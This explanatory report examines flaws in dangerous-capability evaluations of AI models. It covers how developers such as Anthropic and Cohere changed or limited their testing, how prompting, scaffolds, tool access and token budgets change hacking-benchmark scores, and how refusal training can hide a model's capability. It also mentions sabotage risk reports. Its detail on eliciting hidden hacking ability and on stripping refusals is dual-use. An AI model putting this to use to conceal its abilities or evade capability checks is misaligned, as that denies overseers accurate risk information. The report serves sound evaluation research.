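# Flaws in dangerous-capability evaluations as a reason to skip or limit them

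## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and what makes one valid

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous work such as AI research. Developers usually run them before releasing a model and use the results to decide how strong its safeguards should be. By December 2025, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that itself tests advanced models.

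Dangerous-capability evaluations have many critics, including people who run them. Most of these critics want better tests, but a developer can cite the flaws they identify as a reason to run fewer. Judging that argument requires knowing which conclusion the developer meant a test to support, because a flaw can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another.

### From a score to a decision

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis treats evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims that measurement supports. One of her examples is a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This result is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose own experiment has failed, though the two abilities may overlap. Knowing the limits of the evidence helps evaluators choose the next test, and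 Batalis does not present those limits as an objection to evaluations.

A developer who wants to act on the planted-errors score has to draw three conclusions. The first, from score to capability, is that the model can troubleshoot in general, with other protocols, other prompts and errors that nobody planted. The second, from capability to risk, is that this ability would bring some particular person closer to a weapon. The third, from risk to decision, is that the added danger justifies delaying the release or paying for safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which borrows from the theory of educational testing, divides this reasoning into more steps and adds that the more general a conclusion is, the more evidence it needs.

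Evaluations say least about the middle step. Capability tests show what a model can do and cannot express risk on their own, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, and developers have little guidance on how to feed the results into a risk estimate. One approach appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers. It combines the measured effect of the model with the number of potential attackers, the likelihood that they pursue harm and their chance of success in real conditions. In its simplest form this is a product:

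extra successful attacks ≈ number of potential attackers × probability that each one tries × increase in the probability that an attempt succeeds

An evaluation helps estimate only the last factor. Estimates of the others come from intelligence work, history and expert judgement, and the Forum concedes that there is no agreed method for combining the factors.

The last factor also varies with the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor's position to a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training, materials and a laboratory. A model adds rungs, and the same rungs may be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reach its goal but leave a novice far short. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus that people with only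 the internet had. However, in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, model access had no significant effect on completing multistage work.

Evaluation designers should choose the test last, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends. They should start with the safety question, then identify the threat, the capability the threat depends on, and the level at which that capability becomes dangerous.

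### Kinds of test, from cheapest to most realistic

Question sets are the easiest evaluations to run, because a program marks the answers and a developer can finish a batch within days. However, a model that answers questions about a task correctly may not be able to carry it out, and a correct answer shows less knowledge when the question is multiple-choice. Batalis illustrates the second point by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, then asking again with London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. Many people who fail the open question will pass the multiple-choice one.

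Automated agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a typical hacking exercise, the model works in a sealed computer environment and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text. In a software exercise, it has to fix a real bug in a program. These tasks are closer to real work, but they isolate one piece of it and leave out the surrounding obstacles.

In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, follow up the model's promising answers and judge whether its advice would work. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a round of assessment including such work takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a level of concern.

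An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the groups. Without random assignment, a difference might only reflect more motivated or more capable people choosing to use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" differently, for changes in performance between model versions, a measurement that involves no human participants.

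Simulations of a whole attack are the most realistic evaluations and the most expensive. Luca Righetti proposed one in *dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, perhaps three months and access to a garage-style laboratory, and would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the hand skills on their own. Even this trial would differ from a real attack, because the organisers must use harmless stand-ins for legal and safety reasons, and they remove obstacles that a real attacker would face by supplying a laboratory and a clear goal.

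Developers rarely run all of these on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence but allows departures from it. A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model, mostly on question sets, with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores higher and may be near a level of concern, a *bottleneck assessment* checks for a specific skill that experts think stands between an attacker and success, such as laboratory technique. If no bottleneck remains, a *threat simulation assessment* runs large parts of the attack from end to end. The Forum accepts that developers can skip the whole procedure for models well below the frontier, and it suggests running simulations periodically, since they may not be feasible for every release. A missing test is therefore not proof of neglect. Its importance depends on which conclusion it would have supported and whether evidence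 that is easier to gather supports the same conclusion.

### How a safety framework uses the results

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking test results to safeguards. Its core is a promise to act if a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer promising to tighten security, control access and monitor use if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

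In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at this level, and during development as well at the "Critical" level. The definition doesn't include a test score, so someone has to decide which scores count as "meaningful" help. Developers often also set the pass mark some way below the capability threshold, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) from Google DeepMind describes, so that they get a warning while there is still time to prepare.

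METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out the model's full ability in seven. The policies also change. Anthropic substantially rewrote its own in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, and that outside checks on compliance remain limited. In most cases, the developer interprets its own results.

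### Construct and external validity

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. It is therefore a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, a point that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A critic who calls a test "invalid" needs to say which conclusion the result fails to support.

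A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold for other people, tasks and settings. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, can illustrate both. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a worked example. The test is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model solves short word problems and gets a mark for each answer that exactly matches the correct one.

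Suppose a model gets 90% of the GSM8K problems right. Construct validity is whether that score reflects reasoning. The score may be too low if a model that reasons well misreads the English or makes arithmetic mistakes. It may be too high if a model that reasons badly has seen the problems, or close copies, in its training data; models did significantly worse on fresh questions of the same kind. Even if the score reflects reasoning accurately, it may lack external validity. School problems are short and tidy, and a model that solves them may not manage an engineer's calculation with missing figures and awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning in general need more care.

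A test of virology questions can have the same faults as a test of school problems. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also score low because it declines to answer, and a careless evaluator will record the refusal as ignorance.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The sample may miss benchmarks that companies build and release without peer review, so the figures provide little direct evidence about in-house safety tests. Tests of the same ability should rank models more alike than tests of different abilities do, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) did not find this pattern across 56 benchmarks. One likely reason is that stronger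 models do better at nearly everything. This helps with a relative capability assessment, which only needs to place a model among its predecessors, but not with detecting a particular dangerous skill.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Rule-in evidence is strong enough to show that a model has a capability, and rule-out evidence is strong enough to show that it doesn't. A single genuine success can rule a capability in. For example, a model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can break into that system. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on ability. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with better elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training.

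When a model fails a test for some ability, how strongly that suggests the ability is absent depends on how likely the test was to detect it. Suppose evaluators think it 50% likely that a model has the ability, and their methods would bring it out 60% of the time if it were there. If the model fails the test, the probability drops to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1), or about 29%. If their methods worked 95% of the time, it would drop to about 5%. Evaluators can't learn this detection rate from the failed test itself.

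Righetti seems to claim the reverse, that a model that fails is probably safe, while one that succeeds may still not be dangerous. The two positions are compatible because Barnett and Thiergart are writing about the step from score to capability, while Righetti is mostly concerned with the step from capability to risk, where the test is much easier than the harmful act. Passing a virology quiz shows only that a model can answer the quiz, whereas failing at something easy and necessary suggests that it can't do the whole task. That inference holds only if the failure is genuine and the skill is necessary. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails at devising novel biological threats might still contribute to a weapon in other ways.

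Ruling out a dangerous capability therefore requires evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough to find it, and a margin between the model's measured ability and the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at drawing out harmful abilities, perhaps by testing versions of the model without safety training. Even that may not be enough for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is so weak that hardly anyone would expect later tools to make it catastrophic, but this argument gets harder to make as models improve. To rule out a capability, an uplift study also needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A small trial that finds no significant difference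 may have missed a real one.

Close to a threshold, few developers can meet these demands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Whether a model is released with stronger protections then depends largely on what a framework prescribes for an inconclusive result. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Under a framework that required proof of danger first, the same evidence would have led to a release without those protections.

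### Where the four main critiques strike

Critics question the step from score to capability when they say that evaluators test models below full strength, or that uplift studies are so small that chance can hide a real effect or imitate one. Those who call benchmarks poor proxies for the harmful task question the step from capability to risk. Those who say developers set danger thresholds arbitrarily question the step from risk to decision, and their objection would apply even if every measurement were perfect.

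## Establishing what the developer left out and the reason it gave

A developer that cites a flaw in a test may have stopped testing altogether or only stopped treating the result as final. Either could be called "abandoning evaluations", but they leave outsiders with very different amounts of evidence. The developer's own documents are the best source for what it stopped doing and the reason it gave.

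### Five moves that look alike

| Move | What the developer still learns about the model | What to look for in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Running no test | Nothing from its own testing | A policy or report with no test for the risk in question |
| Dropping a saturated test | As much as before, if a harder test replaces it | A replacement that covers the same ability |
| Running a smaller set, or testing less often | Less, or the same but later | The list of tests and the interval between rounds |
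| Keeping a test but no longer letting it decide | As much as before | Who decides instead, and on what evidence |
| Applying safeguards without waiting for proof | As much as before, unless testing stops once the safeguards are on | Tests for the next, more dangerous level |

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that the scores no longer distinguish between them. Dropping a saturated test loses little, because another near-perfect score would add almost no information. But a high score on a dangerous-capability test is a reason for concern. If the developer drops the test without adding a harder one and later reports no worrying results, readers may wrongly conclude that there is less reason for concern.

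Applying safeguards early is the only move in the table that errs towards caution. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes it calling the decision "a precautionary and provisional action". A developer that does this has skipped a final verdict on the model, which can look like skipping the test in written records.

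A missing report is also easy to mistake for a missing test. It establishes only that the developer published nothing.

### Kinds of reason

Developers can defend any of these moves on several grounds, and each needs a different check. A developer that doubts a test's validity is claiming that the test can't support a particular conclusion, and it should be able to name that conclusion. Objections about cost and speed would apply even to a perfect test. An appeal to competition is usually about what the developer does with a result, such as delaying a release, and rarely about the measurement. A claim that the model is not at the frontier is about the model rather than the test, and it can be checked by comparing the model with an older one that has already been tested.

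Some developers doubt the threat more than they doubt the evaluation. They may argue that nobody has shown that language models make biological attacks more likely, however well the models score. This objection is about whether capability leads to risk, so improving the evaluation would not resolve it.

Documents show what reason a developer gave and whether the reason fits the decision. They don't show motive.

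### Anthropic's policy, from fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It called the sets of safeguards attached to the policy's thresholds AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 3.0, released in February 2026, attracted most of the attention, but Anthropic had already loosened its testing rules in October 2024.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced evaluations specified in advance with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It extended the time limit between full rounds of testing from three months of accumulated improvements to six, with an earlier round if effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It also removed the rules on spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping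 a sixfold buffer between tested models and the threshold.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It said that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. Anthropic used these reasons, which concern validity and speed, to justify different and less frequent tests.

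The company's review of its first year gives some support to the argument about speed. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy updates that its latest evaluations were three days late because teams had taken extra time to improve elicitation. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though Anthropic judged the risk of substantially underestimating the model to be low. A longer interval addresses the shortage of time, but it also gives a model twice as long to change between full assessments. The change to the buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and it said that its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin. It then replaced the number with a general requirement for informal estimates.

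On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence "is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. This doubt led the company to publish more evidence, in a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. It had promised such a report for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

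Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 and explained that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't strongly show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a physical laboratory to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

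Anthropic named ambiguity as one of three pressures on its old policy. The other two, which have nothing to do with whether a test is valid, were a political climate hostile to regulation and the near-impossibility of meeting the strictest safeguards alone. On the safeguards, it cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

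They instead concern what happens after a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version kept the tests but no longer treated any named test as decisive, and Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

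### Karnofsky's grey zone and the pressure on results

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite for about a year and led the work on it, has given a fuller account, speaking for himself and not for the company. He puts less weight on politics than the announcement does. He thinks the lack of regulation was already well known, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct faults in the design.

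Karnofsky thinks the central mistake was assuming that a single line would separate safe models from dangerous ones. On that assumption, a developer would cross the line before it had imposed serious risk on anyone, and the evidence would by then be strong enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. But in biology, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case in May 2025 that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a grey zone and expects developers to spend a long time in it.

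The old policy would make a company stop at the beginning of the zone, when it can no longer show that risk is low, but everyone else wants proof of danger and would be convinced only at the end. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing alone in between would look deluded and alarmist and would encourage its competitors. He doesn't rule out that a unilateral pause might sometimes be right, but he opposes committing to one in advance.

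His other argument is about incentives inside the company. Two of the higher thresholds covered substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed either, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that Karnofsky considered extremely damaging to the company and of little benefit to the public. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked these capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls, but he thinks people will find it easier to report risk honestly when a frank answer no longer triggers a pause or slowdown.

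This is first-hand testimony, though it comes from an advocate of the change. The two arguments also depend on each other, because a heavy penalty can bias a result only where there is room for judgement, as there is in the grey zone. The bias is towards finding the capability absent, so a verdict of "threshold not crossed" deserves more scrutiny when the evidence was ambiguous and crossing the threshold would have brought the developer a heavy penalty.

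Removing the penalty makes a result easier to report but also easier to ignore, because the result no longer triggers anything. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new text forces a company to write good reports. He relies on committed staff, the embarrassment of missing public goals, and outsiders who compare what companies publish. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the update "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". Both of Karnofsky's arguments are about how much should follow automatically from evaluation results, and neither is a reason to run fewer evaluations.

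### What the policy still requires

Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic must document its capability evaluations and their results, describe its safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. It also promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is dangerous, for example through capability evaluations.

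Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next Risk Report, when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic decides that a release is not a significant advance, it doesn't have to analyse the model separately, so several months may pass before the model appears in a Risk Report.

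The policy doesn't require any particular evaluation or set a pass mark for one, so a reader has to compare two models' reports to find out whether Anthropic dropped a biology test between them. External review would help, but it is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review and calls the practice an experiment.

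Measured against the table, Anthropic has continued testing but runs full assessments less often, no longer fixes its tests in advance and has weakened the link between results and consequences.

### Cohere and the evidence on biological risk

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, took a different position in February 2025. In the post announcing its safety framework, it wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025). In the framework, Cohere describes how other developers set thresholds for biological, nuclear and autonomous capabilities, but objects that studies of whether these capabilities will arise and cause harm "are limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" (Cohere, 2025). Its assurance work covers risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". The framework's worked examples are discriminatory output, insecure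 code, child sexual abuse material and malware.

Cohere writes that the field needs better methods for assessing catastrophic capabilities, and it does not conclude that nobody should test for them. But it commits itself to no such test in the meantime, and the test it does apply before a launch could not serve as a substitute. Cohere considers a model acceptable when evaluations show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, meaning that performance and security have held steady or improved. A new model that was much better than its predecessor at planning laboratory work with viruses would pass, because the test is designed to catch deterioration and this danger would come from an improvement.

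The framework links to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review that Cohere's research lab led with academics and policy researchers from several other institutions. In it, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined two ways AI might make biological attacks easier: language models that help people find information and make plans, and specialised biological tools that help design harmful agents. For each, they asked whether the account of the threat was sound and whether the methods for testing it were robust.

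Peppin and colleagues found four studies on information and planning. One gave language models to small groups of students and reported worrying results, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, both made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving the sample size or enough detail to assess significance. Peppin and colleagues add that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack. Someone must still obtain materials, make the agent, test it and disperse it, and they found no empirical study connecting help from a language model to those later stages.

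Their doubts about biological tools were more technical. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes performed worse in drug design than experimentally determined structures. Such models also struggle to account for conditions such as temperature and acidity, and the data for training them are expensive and often proprietary. They thought the risk lay mainly with states and other sophisticated users, because using such a model to make a weapon would still require laboratory skill and equipment.

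They concluded that the available literature did not show an immediate risk from current models, but wrote that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible" and called for continual assessment of new generations. Two of their recommendations favour less testing of some kinds. They would concentrate on models built or adapted for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", and oppose mandating assessments that lack rigour. A company selling general-purpose models could cite both. However, their leading recommendation is to study the whole chain from intention to release, which requires far more than the question sets most developers run.

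Cohere also summarizes the evidence more harshly than the review does. It says existing research "does not systematically compare" language models with tools such as the internet, but three of the four studies in the review made that comparison. The better criticism is that these studies were small or poorly documented, which weakens the reassuring results as well.

The evidence has also aged. The four studies tested models no newer than Claude 3, and the 2024 paper also reported OpenAI's finding that its model o1 helped experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Of the two more recent studies described earlier, the one on writing protocols found a large effect, but the laboratory trial did not. Less was "observable today" in February 2025 than in late 2026. When Cohere (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, it still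 pointed to the same framework.

Cohere also rates malicious uses such as writing malware as unlikely because its models run inside businesses that control what employees may do with them. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of anyone's studies. Cohere acknowledges that a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. By the same reasoning, so would a model that anyone can download. In May 2026 the company released the weights (numerical parameters) of Command A+ under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The model card from Cohere Labs (2026) contains no dangerous-capability results and doesn't explain their absence, though Cohere may have run tests that it did not list there. The argument from business use does not cover this release, because a corporate customer's rules for its staff don't apply to other people who download the weights.

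### Releases where the stated reason was different, or absent

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card. This was a reason for not publishing a report, and it left open which tests OpenAI had run. It concerned how the model ranked against others and did not suggest that the tests were invalid. Outsiders could have checked the claim if OpenAI had published a comparison of GPT-4.1's dangerous abilities with those of an already assessed model. Overall rank is a weaker guide, because a model can trail the frontier overall and still be better than its predecessors at coding or biology.

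xAI's Grok 4 is an example of a late report. The company released the model in July 2025 and published a model card in August, with results from biology and hacking tests. Anyone who had concluded in July that xAI ran no such tests would have been wrong, though for those weeks the public had no results to examine. The delay alone reveals nothing about the reason for it.

Both companies have published safety frameworks, and so has Meta, long a leading developer of open-weight models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. A framework lists the risks a company says it manages, but readers need the report on a given model to establish whether the company tested that model for them.

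### How many developers test, and how many reject testing

None of these companies has argued outright that it should run no tests because the tests are invalid, and a critic who attributes that argument to one of them is adding a step the company did not write down. Cohere comes closest, since it calls the research immature and directs its own assurance work elsewhere, but it presents the immaturity as a reason to develop better methods. Anthropic makes the most detailed complaint about what evaluations can establish, but continues to run them. OpenAI stated a different reason for GPT-4.1, which was the model's position relative to the frontier.

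Counts of safety frameworks reveal little about which developers run tests. METR includes Cohere among the twelve developers with published policies, although Cohere does not commit to testing for biological weapons or autonomy. Even the nine policies with capability thresholds are only evidence of what developers intend to do. The number of companies that ran a given test on their latest model can only come from their reports on individual models.

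The commitments also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy from before the 2026 rewrite. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only written policies, and a company may do more or less in practice.

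Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions, including pauses in development. A developer with a policy like that can drop a test without breaking any promise. Some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification, and where they kept no log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a reasoned adjustment or a retreat from the commitment. Anthropic's 2024 changes are traceable only because it kept a log. If a developer has no log, the only way to find a dropped test is to compare the old and new versions of its policy, and then compare its model reports.

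## Checking whether the model was tested at full strength

A model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability, or because the developer gave it a poor prompt, no tools or too little time. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what a determined user could get it to do. Several well-documented cases show a large gap, but its size varies widely between tasks and models, so a reader has to check how the developer ran the particular test.

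### What raises a score

The wording of the prompt is the easiest thing to change. Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models, cites an Anthropic post reporting that trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), can change accuracy by about five percentage points. Other researchers found differences of up to 76 points in some open-source models.

Evaluators can also ask the model to plan or reason step by step, and give it tools such as a command line. They can place it in a scaffold, a program that feeds the result of each action back to the model and prompts it for the next one. They can allow several attempts or more computation per attempt, undo the model's training to refuse, or fine-tune it (train it further on the task). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes many of these methods in *A structured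 protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). The paper cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Whether an evaluator should count that as success depends on how easily an attacker could recognize a failure and try again. A hacker sees at once whether a break-in worked and can easily retry, while someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that it was wrong.

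METR (2024) advises evaluators to separate real failures from spurious ones, which have little to do with the model. If a tool crashes, for example, the evaluator can repair it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. For real failures, the evaluator should try to improve the agent on a separate set of practice tasks, then accept whatever failures remain in the test. An evaluator who practiced on the test tasks could tune the agent to them and overstate its ability.

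### A worked example: InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF, released in 2023, is a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises in which the solver must retrieve hidden text called a flag. The benchmark's creators reported in an early paper that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, which suggested little hacking ability. Later that year the developers of an agent called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100 and credited specially built interactive tools. In December 2024 *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, reported a score of 81 out of 85 (95%) with only simple, well-known methods.

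Elicitation does not explain all of that rise, because the teams used different models and left out different tasks. Palisade excluded 15, mostly because they needed internet resources that were unavailable. The fairest comparison is between Palisade's own results for one model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 tasks:

| How Palisade ran GPT-4o | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, up to 10 actions, one attempt | 26 of 85 |
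| Basic agent, up to 10 actions, ten attempts | 43 of 85 |
| Improved agent, up to 30 actions, five attempts | 79 of 85 |

The improved agent could see its full history, where the basic one saw only its last five steps. It had common hacking programs installed in advance, gave its commands in a fixed format so that they ran reliably, and stopped once to make a plan. It also wrote out a thought before each action, a method called ReAct, which Turtayev and colleagues considered their most important improvement. (The headline figure of 81 came from the same agent with a stronger model, o1-preview, making the plan.)

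They then took the agent that had solved 81 tasks and changed one component at a time. It solved four fewer tasks when limited to ten actions again, three fewer without the extra software, three fewer without the plan, and eight fewer without the fixed output format. An evaluator who forgets one of these techniques may therefore underestimate the model only slightly, while one who uses none of them can miss two-thirds of what it can do. More attempts would not have made up the difference. If GPT-4o had had the same 31% chance on every task, the basic agent would have solved about 97% of them in ten attempts. It solved half, which means that many tasks were close to impossible for it however often it tried.

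Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The agent occasionally guessed flags that belonged to other tasks, and when Palisade asked it to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks looked easy. Subtracting all nine from GPT-4o's 79 still leaves 70. GPT-4o had the same training data when it scored 26, so memorised answers are unlikely to account for most of the gain.

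A published score of 29% on the benchmark had suggested that models were poor hackers, but within nine months a small team reached 95% using existing methods. The benchmark is now saturated, and evaluators have moved on to harder hacking tests.

### How much computation the model may use

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write during a task. Until late 2025, this limit often made little difference to hacking results because models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that newer models can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An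 average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, but a full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

A token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

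More computation does not always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than most published tests allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
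| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. HealthBench scores rose almost not at all with a budget hundreds of times larger, so a low score can't always be blamed on too few tokens. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

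Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so testing on a small budget can make a new model look closer in capability to its predecessor than it is.

Generous testing can overstate how much an attacker would get from a model. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. In one version, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. An attacker who cannot check the answers would get less from the model than the higher figure suggests.

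Because of these differences, AISI and McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores at a range of compute budgets. If scores level off as the budget grows, more computation of the same kind would probably add little, but if they are still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

### Refusals, and models that anyone can download

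The result of a test run after refusal training depends on both what the model knows and how often it declines to share it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should measure these separately, by testing a version that does not refuse as well as the version they release.

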